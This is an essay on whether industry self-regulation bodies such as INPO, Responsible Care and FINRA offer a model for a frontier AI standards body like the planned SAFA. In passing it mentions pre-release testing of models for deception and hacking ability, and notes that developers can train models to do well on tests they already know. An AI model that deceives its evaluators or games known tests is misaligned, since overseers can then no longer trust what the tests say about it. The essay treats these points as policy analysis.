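In August, Pate went to a committee of the company's board and told the directors that the company's approach to running nuclear plants had not changed and that any improvements probably wouldn't last. INPO gave the idle plant another rating of 5 in the autumn. When its evaluators met the chief executive in October, he asked, in effect, why they were telling him about all these problems when he had just reorganised. In December, after some resistance from the company, an INPO manager read the interviews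 from its internal investigation. Witnesses had described video games, rubber-band fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

On 11 January 1988 Pate sent the committee a 12-page letter. He called the crews' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" but put most of the blame on senior management. He pointed out that the company had removed operators, supervisors and the plant manager from their jobs, and apparently nobody at headquarters. He also said INPO was asking the chief executive to send copies to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. The co-owners were also INPO members and had money invested in the plant, which was producing no electricity.

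Austin (1988), the company's president, forwarded the letter to the NRC on 29 January. In his covering note he accepted full responsibility on behalf of senior management but said the letter raised "no new substantive issues". He resigned five days later, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a campaign group. The company announced a new president on 7 March, according to the NRC's *Preliminary Notification of Event or Unusual Occurrence* (1988).

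Trout, citing Rees, writes that INPO got both the president and the chief executive fired by leaking damaging information to the NRC. "Leaking" is the wrong word, since Pate asked the company to hand over the letter and told its directors he was doing so. INPO probably did help force the change at the top, since the president had survived ten months of the shutdown and then resigned within a month of the letter.

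But Peach Bottom is poor evidence that INPO could have managed without the NRC. Twenty-seven months passed between INPO's warning in 1984 and the shutdown. The insurer, NEIL, also knew about the problems, because the company had told INPO in November 1984 to give NEIL every evaluation report. Neither the private warnings nor the insurer had stopped operators from sleeping on duty. By the time Pate's letter reached the directors, the NRC had kept both reactors shut for more than nine months.

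Pate also complained that the company's recovery plan relied on too many outside watchers, who would undermine the managers responsible for the plant. He thought the operators had probably behaved worse because they resented the General Electric engineers. He may have been right, but those engineers had discovered what INPO had missed on its periodic visits.

### Better plants and several possible reasons

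Nuclear plants have improved a great deal since INPO began. In the early 1980s, according to INPO, a typical plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have produced at constant full power. By 2007 the median was above 91%. By then, automatic emergency shutdowns at a typical plant had also fallen from six a year to none, and workers' radiation doses and accident rates had both fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels.

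INPO's contribution is hard to measure because every operator joined, leaving no non-members for comparison. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to model INPO's effect in 1998. Their results suggested that its work had reduced unexpected shutdowns and increased output. Any such estimate depends on assumptions about what would have happened without INPO.

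Other changes may also have improved the plants' performance. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* argues that the accident led to increasingly strict federal safety standards between 1979 and 1985, INPO's first years. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces the industry's safety culture, if it ever had a strong one, to protesters who learned enough engineering to find faults in particular plants. Companies also replaced worn-out equipment, and INPO itself attributes some of the better performance to new steam generators. The improvement may also look larger than it was, since plants in the early 1980s probably spent extra time shut down for modifications the government ordered after the accident.

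Operators also had a commercial reason to improve. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown costs about $10m. A plant with six a year would therefore lose about $60m, so its owner would want fewer shutdowns even if INPO did not exist. INPO may still have helped by showing the owner how other plants avoided them.

The absence of another Three Mile Island in the United States is weak evidence that INPO made plants safer. If each of 100 reactors had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident every year, they would have an average of 0.45 accidents over 45 years, and the chance of having none would be about 64%. At 1 in 1,000 a year, that chance would be only about 1%. A clean record therefore suggests that the plants are not terribly dangerous, but it can't show whether INPO made them ten times safer.

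### The hole at Davis-Besse

In early 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid from leaking cooling water had eaten a cavity through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining still held back the high-pressure water that cooled the fuel. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have started losing that water.

Corrosion on this scale takes years, and INPO's teams visit about every two years, so they would normally have been to the plant while the hole was growing. The NRC, which keeps inspectors at every plant, also failed to catch it in time. INPO later called the discovery a defining moment for the industry and blamed shortcomings in the plant's safety culture. That conclusion is awkward for INPO because judging how people run a plant is supposed to be its strength.

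INPO's response was thorough. It told every plant to discuss the case with its managers and supervisors, examine its own respect for safety and track down any unexplained readings, and INPO's teams checked that every plant had done so. In 2003, a year too late, it also began special visits to look for this type of corrosion. Leaks from such systems had been causing notable problems since the early 1980s, and the industry had been writing guidance on damaged materials since 1998. INPO had already started similar visits for steam generators in 1996 and for another type of reactor vessel in 2001.

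Outsiders can't tell exactly what went wrong with INPO's reviews. Its evaluators might have overlooked the leak, which would be a reason to train them differently, or they might have warned the owner and been ignored, which would be a reason to give INPO more power. The evaluation reports would help settle the question, but INPO and its members keep them confidential.

The 1992 appeals court ruling protected this secrecy to encourage frank reporting. INPO encourages plants to let the NRC read their results on site, but people who live near a plant have no such access and may learn its grade only by luck. Bradshaw told readers of his union's website that Nine Mile Point was a grade 2 plant, with no apparent harm to anyone. INPO could publish grades after perhaps five years, when they would embarrass fewer people. Researchers could then check whether low grades had predicted trouble.

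### How far the comparison with AI goes

Many writers think AI companies should learn from nuclear power. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of this work, describes the research on domestic safety regulation as quite optimistic. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws four lessons from nuclear power and four from aviation for bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, and concludes that voluntary programmes can do useful safety work. Akhil Bhardwaj makes the most direct case in Live Science, arguing that frontier developers are now hostages of one another too. He proposes that they examine each other's models before release, with the government in the background to enforce the rules.

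INPO depended on conditions that AI developers only partly share.

| Condition | Nuclear operators | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Members can't easily take one another's customers | Mostly true in 1979, less so after electricity deregulation | False |
| A regulator can stop the work | The NRC can close a plant | American evaluators and advisers have no such power |
| Members share the cost of accidents | Through NEIL | No mutual insurer for catastrophes |
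| Members use similar technology | Mostly large water-cooled reactors that change slowly | Broadly similar models that change within months |
| Safer operation also earns money | Fewer shutdowns mean more electricity to sell | True for everyday reliability, much less so for rare disasters |
| Every company belongs | Yes, among existing operators | No: xAI and the Chinese developers are outside the Forum |
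| One accident hurts everyone | Three Mile Island showed this | Likely, but no accident on that scale has tested it |

Competition would be the biggest obstacle to similar visits between AI companies. An engineer from one power company who spends two weeks at another's plant may learn a better way to maintain a pump without either company losing a customer. An engineer from Google who spent two weeks watching Anthropic test an unreleased model would learn things that Google could sell. INPO tells its members not to use what they learn for commercial advantage, but that rule is much easier to follow when there is little advantage to gain. A body for AI could send its own staff or independent testers instead, but it would lose some of the peer pressure that Rees thought mattered most, because the critics would no longer be people who do the same job.

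Because nuclear plants use similar technology, INPO can also use the same objectives for years. A good inspection of a frontier model could be out of date within months, well before the next visit under a two-year cycle. An AI body would therefore have to inspect the company's habits, such as whether managers delay a release when a test looks wrong. INPO's teams have experience judging such habits, although that judgement can fail badly, as it did at Davis-Besse.

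The financial incentive to follow safety advice also differs. A nuclear plant earns nothing while it is shut down, so many of INPO's recommendations eventually pay for themselves by preventing shutdowns. A developer that runs the break-in test for another month may gain nothing and lose customers to its rivals.

*Beyond Training* (2026) compares four ways of governing AI systems while they run, and rates self-regulation without an independent certifier as the weakest. Several of the methods it considers need somebody trustworthy to confirm that a system is what its owner claims, and companies can't convincingly do that for themselves. The rating doesn't cover industry bodies that set up accredited laboratories or independent auditors, which the paper says could score better. INPO falls somewhere between these two kinds of self-regulation, since its inspectors don't work for the plant they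 grade but its members elect the board.

Bhardwaj accepts that private cooperation works only inside a wider system of public authority. Even in nuclear power, that authority may be weakening. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's reviews are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". He has defended plans for fewer government inspections partly by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. If that culture depends on fear of the NRC, using it to justify fewer inspections is risky. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) argues that AI companies' claims to need electricity urgently have pushed regulators to reconsider long-established safety principles.

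INPO is also having trouble with newcomers. Of nine companies in a federal programme to start up new kinds of reactor, only one had joined INPO's programme for suppliers by April 2026. Aalo Atomics, one of the others, said it was too early to commit fully without knowing how the NRC would oversee small reactors. Many of these start-ups have never built a reactor and haven't seen what INPO's advice can save them. They also don't remember Three Mile Island as a threat to their businesses. A young AI developer might view an AI version of INPO similarly.

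Trout thinks the Frontier Model Forum has "a very long way to go" before it resembles INPO. He proposes that governments supply one of the missing conditions by requiring developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual that they own together. Each developer would then have a vote on the insurer's board and a financial reason to care how the others behaved. But a mutual with so few members would struggle to spread the risk. Trout estimates that commercial insurers can cover at most about $20bn. If 25 companies shared a loss of that size equally, each would pay $800m, while five developers would pay $4bn each.

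## What makes members follow the advice

Nuclear operators that ignored INPO risked an awkward meeting with their own directors and, ultimately, a shutdown order from the regulator. Most advisory bodies lack this backing, so they depend on members choosing to act. A member's polite agreement is easy to mistake for action.

Suppose the shared body advises developers to allow at least three hours for each attempt in the break-in test, because one-hour attempts missed a dangerous model. A developer's response can reach any of four stages.

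| Stage | What the developer does | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Says that short tests can mislead | A public statement |
| Adoption on paper | Writes three-hour attempts into its safety framework | The framework |
| Carrying it out | Runs three-hour attempts before every release | Test logs |
| Greater safety | Releases fewer models that can break into networks | Incidents over several years, compared with those of developers that ignored the advice |

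A developer can stop following the advice at any stage. It might write "three hours" in its framework but cut the test short when a release is late, or run the full test and release the model anyway. The later stages matter most but are harder to observe, so many studies measure an early one.

### Responsible Care without an iron fist

The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is the best-studied case, partly because some companies joined and others didn't. The industry's trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, made the programme a condition of membership. Every member therefore formally adopted it, and researchers could study whether adopting it changed what members did.

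Members accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to set goals but didn't specify how ambitious they should be. A company could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction" of waste by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did so in the programme's first decade.

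Campaigners could easily check one of the members' promises, which was to make their safety and environmental policies public. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group called 192 member plants and asked nine questions about those policies. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews by other companies in 1996. When the campaigners repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of plants were willing and able to give the information.

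In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox examined whether members' plants became cleaner, using the toxic emissions that 3,606 plants reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and its branch of the industry, and checked whether its actual emissions were higher or lower.

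The companies that joined tended to be larger, better known and dirtier than others in the same branch. After the programme began, they also improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was small, about a ninth of the standard deviation of companies' yearly changes, and it was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared companies only with their own earlier records. But that test relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it had little chance of detecting an effect in either direction.

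A before-and-after comparison gives a similar result. From 1990, non-members' yearly emissions cuts were about 11 percentage points larger than before, while members' cuts grew by only about two points. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so members could have truthfully advertised large improvements unrelated to the programme. Lenox told Duke's student newspaper that public pressure and more efficient production were the main causes of the improvements (Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002)).

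King and Lenox suggest that membership worked as a "smoke screen" because outsiders could not tell careful companies from careless ones once all of them had signed the same codes. They also mention kinder explanations. Members may have reported their emissions more fully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were, or the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it.

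### Dirtier plants and fewer accidents

Companies chose whether to join the programme, so it is difficult to compare members with outsiders. The programme will look less effective than it is if companies that find pollution hard to cut are more likely to join, and more effective if companies that were about to clean up anyway are.

The usual remedy is to find something that pushes a company to join but has no direct effect on the plant being studied. An early version of one such study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, uses Dow Chemical as an example. If local politics forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company, because Dow already has to do some of what the programme requires. If Dow then joins, its Louisiana plant enters the programme too, although nothing has changed there, and researchers can study what happens to plants like it.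 The method fails if Dow uses what it learned in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant.

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) used this approach on 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution at the average plant was falling by 4% a year, so joining would have cancelled between three and four years of progress. The size of this effect is uncertain, because the paper's early version, which had fewer plants and measured pollution per employee, found no difference on average and an increase of 7% to 9% in only some of its tests. Like King and Lenox, both versions found no sign that the programme reduced pollution.

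The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, got the opposite result for accidents in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* They counted 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Members' plants had more of these, 1.59 per 100 plants a year compared with 1.12 at other plants, but they may have been more dangerous to begin with. After allowing for size, hazards, past inspections and the decision to join, the researchers estimated that the programme cut accidents at members' plants by 69%, from 4.31 per 100 plants without it to 1.32 with it.

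That figure probably overstates the effect. The result is significant only at the 10% level, and the programme had no significant effect on fatal accidents. When the researchers matched members' plants with similar plants owned by non-members, the estimated fall shrank from 2.99 accidents per 100 plants to 0.66.

The estimates are also inconsistent. The same method predicts 4.31 accidents of all kinds per 100 plants without the programme, but 6.70 accidents connected with the programme's codes or with chemical processes. The second figure can't be higher than the first, because it counts a subset of the same accidents. The study is reasonable evidence that the programme prevented some accidents, but not that it prevented two thirds of them.

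Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the difference between accidents and pollution to companies' financial incentives. A company with fewer accidents has lower insurance and legal costs, and much of the work of preventing them is getting managers to focus on safety. The programme helped with that by making chief executives sign safety reports and answer to their peers at regional meetings. Cutting pollution often meant buying equipment or redesigning a process, and the law didn't restrict several of the chemicals involved, so a company got little in return.

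If they are right, members of a shared body without sanctions will probably follow mainly the advice that also saves them money. A longer break-in test does not, so they would be less likely to follow advice to run one.

The safety benefit may also have faded. Li and colleagues applied a similar model to the years 1995 to 2010 and found no significant effect of membership on accidents. Members may have made the easiest improvements early, outsiders may have caught up, or the earlier estimate may have been partly due to chance.

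### Adding outside auditors

After this criticism, the association approved compulsory certification by independent auditors in 2002. The requirement took effect in 2005, and members had to complete their first round by the end of 2007 and renew every three years. This remedy seemed to follow from King and Lenox's work. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King lists impartial evaluation, outside pressure and a forum for revising the rules among the features of effective programmes. He adds that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise.

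Later studies give little reason to think it did. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, compared the change in members' emissions after certification with the change at other plants, and found no discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison of accidents at 1,136 facilities and also found no significant effect. Serious accidents are rare enough that the study could have missed a modest improvement, but that explanation is weaker for emissions, which plants report every year.

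The auditors may have been checking the wrong thing. They certified members' management practices, but a company can have an excellent procedure for setting pollution targets and still set easy ones. An auditor of the break-in test would make the same mistake by confirming that a developer has a testing policy and a person in charge of it without reading the logs.

The association now publishes some results. Its 2025 fact sheet reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits and that members' hazardous air pollutants have fallen by 6% since 2017 (American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025)). The 2024 edition reported a 2% rise since 2017 and noted that the number of facilities reporting had grown by 14%. The change between editions is hard to interpret, and neither edition compares members with non-members.

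### What investors noticed

Responsible Care may have improved the chemical industry's reputation more than it reduced pollution. Barnett and King found that when one chemical company had an accident, other chemical companies' share prices fell too. This effect grew after the Bhopal disaster and shrank after the industry set up the programme.

Share prices aren't part of any of the four stages. Investors may have concluded that the other companies had become safer, or only that Congress was now less likely to punish them all, and either belief would steady share prices. Companies therefore have a reason to pay for a shared body even if it doesn't change what they do. A long membership list and reliable dues are thus poor evidence that members follow the advice.

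### An oil-industry body inside the lobby

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The presidential commission that investigated wanted the offshore oil industry to create a safety institute, with INPO as one model. It said the institute should be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, the main trade association, because an organisation that lobbies against regulation would struggle to police its members.

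In 2011 the American Petroleum Institute set up the Center for Offshore Safety as part of its own organisation, governed by company executives. The centre shares lessons from incidents, publishes guidance and runs a scheme for outside audits of members' safety management. This goes further than Responsible Care did in its first decade, but the safety advisers still belong to the same organisation as the lobbyists.

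The centre's effect is hard to judge because its annual reports rely on figures that members supply about themselves. A 2013 federal rule also required all offshore operators, members or not, to have audits led by outsiders, so any later improvement could be due to the rule. The commission's worry about independence was sensible, but later events neither confirm nor refute it.

### People who get advice

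Experiments on individuals can at least assign advice at random. In a well-known set that Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger published in 2000, participants estimated the dates of historical events, saw someone else's estimate and then gave a final answer. They gave their own first guess more weight than the advice. In such experiments, people typically move about 30% of the way towards the adviser's estimate. Someone who guessed 1850 and saw 1890 would then settle on 1862, although the average, 1870, would usually be a better estimate if the two people were equally knowledgeable.

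Yaniv and Kleinberger's explanation was that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's. They also found that advisers lost a good reputation more easily than they gained one. An advisory body could respond by publishing its reasoning and evidence with each recommendation and saying less when it is unsure.

Francesca Gino reported in 2008 that people used advice more when they had paid for it than when they got advice of the same quality free. She attributed this to reluctance to waste money already spent. The effect would help a body that charges dues, but the finding needs independent replication before anyone relies on it. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation found misconduct in other papers. She denies committing misconduct.

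Neither experiment is strong evidence of how companies respond to advice. A student who ignores advice about the date of an event loses almost nothing, and no committee has to approve the answer. A developer's dues also pay for a year of guidance, so the cost of any one recommendation is hardly noticeable.

Trials with doctors and other clinicians are more relevant because they measure whether professionals follow recommendations in their real work. Researchers typically count how often clinicians follow a guideline, for example on prescribing, and then tell them how they are doing. The latest Cochrane review, from 2025, covers 292 such studies. On average, feedback raised the share of cases in which clinicians followed the guideline by 6.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2). For example, clinicians who had followed it 60% of the time would now follow it about 66% of the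 time.

That is a worthwhile gain from a cheap method, but clinicians who change a prescription rarely lose business to a rival. Feedback alone is unlikely to persuade a developer to delay a profitable release. It might work better on small habits, such as recording how long each test attempt lasted.

### How AI companies have kept their promises

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and reporting their limitations. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

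Scores averaged 53%, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model and would let a thief run it. Some of the 11 don't mainly develop models, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences. But some companies had published something useful on each part of that commitment without compromising their security.

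The scores measure what companies say they have done, which falls somewhere between adopting advice on paper and carrying it out. A company that tested thoroughly but published nothing would score zero. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they didn't make models that produce any.

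The wording of the commitments made scoring difficult. Scorers had to decide, for instance, what counts as "empowering" a safety team. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76% of the answers. Companies would have had the same trouble working out what they had promised. A shared body can avoid this by stating what evidence would show that a member had followed each recommendation.

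The Frontier Model Forum's six members took the top six places, averaging 74% compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because a company could earn a point largely by belonging to the Forum, which shares information about risks. But that was one question out of 30, so it accounts for at most 3.3 percentage points of the gap.

Other differences between the companies are a more likely explanation. The Forum's members are large or specialised developers with staff to write safety reports, and applicants had to show some commitment to safety before joining. Most of the other companies joined the White House commitments later, although Inflection signed in the first group and scored only 37%. Wang and colleagues had no scores from before the Forum existed, so they can't show whether membership changed anything.

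The scores also suggest that companies need little encouragement to report what their models can do, which helps sell them. All 16 did so, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement to share non-public information with the government, and none got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

Comparisons of developers' safety frameworks show what developers have adopted on paper. In 2025, SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored 12 frameworks against practices from other dangerous industries and gave them between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best part of every rival's framework would have scored 52%. Shared guidance could help a good deal with that kind of copying, but outsiders still would not know whether a developer followed its improved framework.

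### Which features have support

No study has randomly assigned companies to different kinds of advisory body, so the evidence for any single feature's effect is indirect. The ratings below are judgements of how strong that evidence is.

| Feature | Evidence for it | Reason for doubt | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Gujarat's dirtiest factories, which faced closure, cut pollution most; INPO had a regulator behind it | Better audits arrived at the same time in Gujarat, and INPO is one case | Moderate |
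| Measurement of results | Feedback changed clinicians' behaviour; honest audits helped in Gujarat | Certifying chemical companies' management had no detectable effect | Moderate, if someone measures the right thing |
| Purchasers' or insurers' demands | Insurers relied on UL's label; chemical companies may have cut accidents partly to save on insurance and liability | Nobody has isolated the effect of these demands | Weak to moderate |
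| Usable tools | DIERS gave plant engineers simplified equations, and CAST gave airlines specific tasks | No comparison with similar advice that lacked tools | Weak |
| Member authorship | Forum members score higher on the White House commitments | The chemical industry wrote its own codes, and its members' plants got no cleaner as a result | Weak |

Sanctions and measurement depend on each other. A threat of expulsion has little effect if nobody knows which members are careless, and even the best measurements may not change members' behavior if a bad result has no consequences.

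Having members help write the advice may still be useful at the earlier stages. People who helped write a recommendation already know the reasons for it, so they may be less inclined to discount it as somebody else's opinion. They can also spot instructions that wouldn't work in practice. But if they write down only what members already do, every member will appear to follow the advice from the first day without having changed anything.

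A body that can't punish anyone could begin by asking members for a few facts that are hard to fake. For the break-in test, each developer could report how many attempts it made, how long the shortest one lasted, and whether it released the model before the tests were finished. The body could send each developer its own figures alongside the group's, and have someone check a random sample against the logs. If, a year later, the shortest attempts still lasted one hour, the body would know that members weren't following its advice.

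## From advice to binding standards and the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

When members ignore a shared body's advice, it can try to persuade them or, if it has legal authority, compel them. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit, can fine American brokers (firms that buy and sell investments for customers) and put them out of business. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have taken it as the model for a body of their own, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. But FINRA gets its power from Congress, and no law gives the planned authority similar power.

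### How FINRA makes brokers comply

By law, almost every American broker that deals with the public must belong to a registered association, and FINRA is the only one open to general brokers. A broker that dislikes FINRA's decisions can leave only by giving up most of its business. Brokers therefore gain almost no leverage over FINRA by threatening to quit, a threat that weakens voluntary bodies.

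FINRA licenses brokers' staff, writes and enforces rules, watches the markets for insider trading and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). FINRA must send most new rules to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which invites public comment and then approves or rejects them. An approved rule binds every member, including those that opposed it. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, stress that FINRA also enforces laws that Congress passed, so it has much more to enforce than standards the industry wrote for itself.

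FINRA's examiners visit members, riskier members more often, and go through their records. If they find that a broker has charged customers hidden fees, FINRA can settle with the broker or bring a case before a hearing panel, normally a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry. The panel can fine, suspend or expel the broker, which can then appeal to a FINRA council, the SEC and finally a federal court.

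Members pay FINRA well over $1bn a year in fees, based on factors such as their revenue, trading and staff numbers. FINRA has more than 3,000 members, so it could lose any one of them without much trouble. It keeps the fines it collects, but its policy is to spend them on special projects rather than staff pay, so its employees do not earn more by imposing more fines.

FINRA's public governors must outnumber its industry representatives. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) warn in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that this majority may not be enough, because public governors can acquire interests of their own and the board's priorities can drift from the public's.

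Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has often criticized FINRA as too soft on the firms that fund it, and that its former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, thinks its fines are too low. Bennett says some large brokers find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. If compliance cost $10m a year, for example, a broker that ignored the rules and was fined $15m once every four years would save $25m over that period.

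SLCG Economic Consulting found another sign of leniency. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokers "restricted", it did not restrict any, though SLCG thought at least 13 deserved the label. SLCG works for law firms in securities cases and may be inclined to see more bad brokers than FINRA does, but zero is still surprisingly low.

FINRA may also examine firms less often. Mondaq's *Key Takeaways From SIFMA's 2026 Compliance & Legal Seminar* reports plans to extend the "exam backstop", in effect the longest gap between routine examinations, from four years to six. An AI body could not copy that timetable, because a developer may release many models in six years.

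### The broker that FINRA could not expel

Alpine Securities, a small broker in Utah, tested the limits of a private regulator's power. In 2022 a FINRA hearing panel ordered it expelled for misusing customers' money and securities and charging unreasonable fees. Alpine had replaced a $100 annual account fee with one of $5,000 a month. It could stay in business while it appealed within FINRA, but the panel had also ordered it to stop the misconduct. In 2023 FINRA accused Alpine of breaking that order thousands of times and started a fast-track case to expel it immediately.

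Alpine argued in court that the whole arrangement was unconstitutional. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress may let a private organisation help apply the law only if a government agency supervises it. The SEC could review an expulsion, but only after it had taken effect. By then Alpine would have lost its customers and probably closed, so winning the appeal would have done it little good.

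In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 that Alpine was likely to win on this point. FINRA could continue the fast-track proceeding but could not expel Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the deadline for seeking review had passed. The court did not decide whether FINRA as a whole was constitutional. The dissenting judge would have stopped the proceeding. In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to take the case.

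This ruling doesn't threaten an AI body that only gives advice. But if Congress gave such a body the power to ban a developer, a government agency might have to approve the ban before it took effect. A court might let the body hold back one model for a month before any appeal is heard, because that is less drastic than closing a company.

### Thirty days with a frontier model

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI body modelled on FINRA in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026). He told the Los Angeles Times that worries about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had prompted him to publish the proposal (*DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog*, 2026). Industry would provide most of the body's funding, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source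 AI.

The body would choose a set of benchmarks and the scores that make a model "frontier". Models below those scores would be exempt. A developer whose model reached them would share it with the body up to 30 days before release. The body would then test the model for signs of deception and for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. Government agencies and national laboratories would help with the national security tests.

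For the break-in test, the body could build practice networks that the developer has never seen and give the model three hours for each attempt. Hassabis wants the body to write secret tests like this eventually, because developers can train a model to do well on tests they know. At first, though, the body would consult developers when designing its tests.

The consequences of a bad test result would depend on the stage of the plan. Sharing models would be voluntary at first, so a developer whose model got into the network could still release it. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", frontier models would have to pass before being deployed in the United States. Hassabis does not say who would decide that the tests were good enough, or by when. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs research at the non-profit LawZero, told reporters he understood the practical case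 for starting voluntarily but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to a compulsory system.

Binding rules would have gaps too. Kahn points out that a rule for the American market would cover foreign companies that want American customers, but not a model that another government builds for its own army. It would also be hard to enforce against a foreign developer that puts its model online for anyone to download.

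Hassabis had discussed the plan with nearly every major developer before publishing it. OpenAI's Sam Altman called it "thoughtful", and Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella also responded favourably. Hassabis hoped to have the body running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a body closer to the aviation regulator. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes his version as a federal agency with the power, from its first day, to block a release.

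### From a White House draft to a private authority

Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar body, overseen by the SEC, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped design. Kahn explains that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations. But that authority concerns securities, so forcing AI developers to join would probably have needed a new law.

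The plan then stalled. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Ramzanali and Lenhart mention a report that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had privately told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to reach agreement within the industry before the government got involved.

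Anthropic, OpenAI and Google began discussing a standards body before Amodei publicly called for coordination on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two companies on a standards body. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they would go ahead without government oversight.

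Almost everything known about the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA, comes from that one report, which relied on unnamed people familiar with the plan. OpenAI's confirmation covers the joint work but not the details. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* summarises the report and lists four functions:

- supporting outside organisations that test models before release
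- writing guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents
- defining how developers' voluntary safety commitments should work in practice
- setting the qualifications for independent auditors of models and developers.

The third function could be useful because researchers who scored companies on their 2023 promises to the White House had to guess what some of the promises meant. If SAFA specified that "testing for cyber risks" includes three-hour attempts on an unfamiliar network, a developer could no longer claim to have kept the promise after a one-hour test.

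The working group disagrees about whether SAFA should also test models itself. Some members think it should, because they doubt that CAISI, the American government's testing centre, has the resources to test models thoroughly. CAISI's director also resigned in July after about three months, and Kahn reports a belief that the centre had lost influence in power struggles within the administration. But if SAFA tested frontier models, companies that make them would be paying for the assessments, or at least founding the body that made them.

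The group has considered Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser, for chief executive. Former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg were on a shortlist for chair. None of them is known to have accepted. The mix suggests the companies want leaders both parties would take seriously, which would matter if the body later asked Congress for powers.

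Beth Barnes, who founded and heads METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI, are possible scientific advisers. Christiano recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, so he would need to stay out of decisions about OpenAI. METR refuses developers' money, and people might trust it less if Barnes advised a body that accepts such money.

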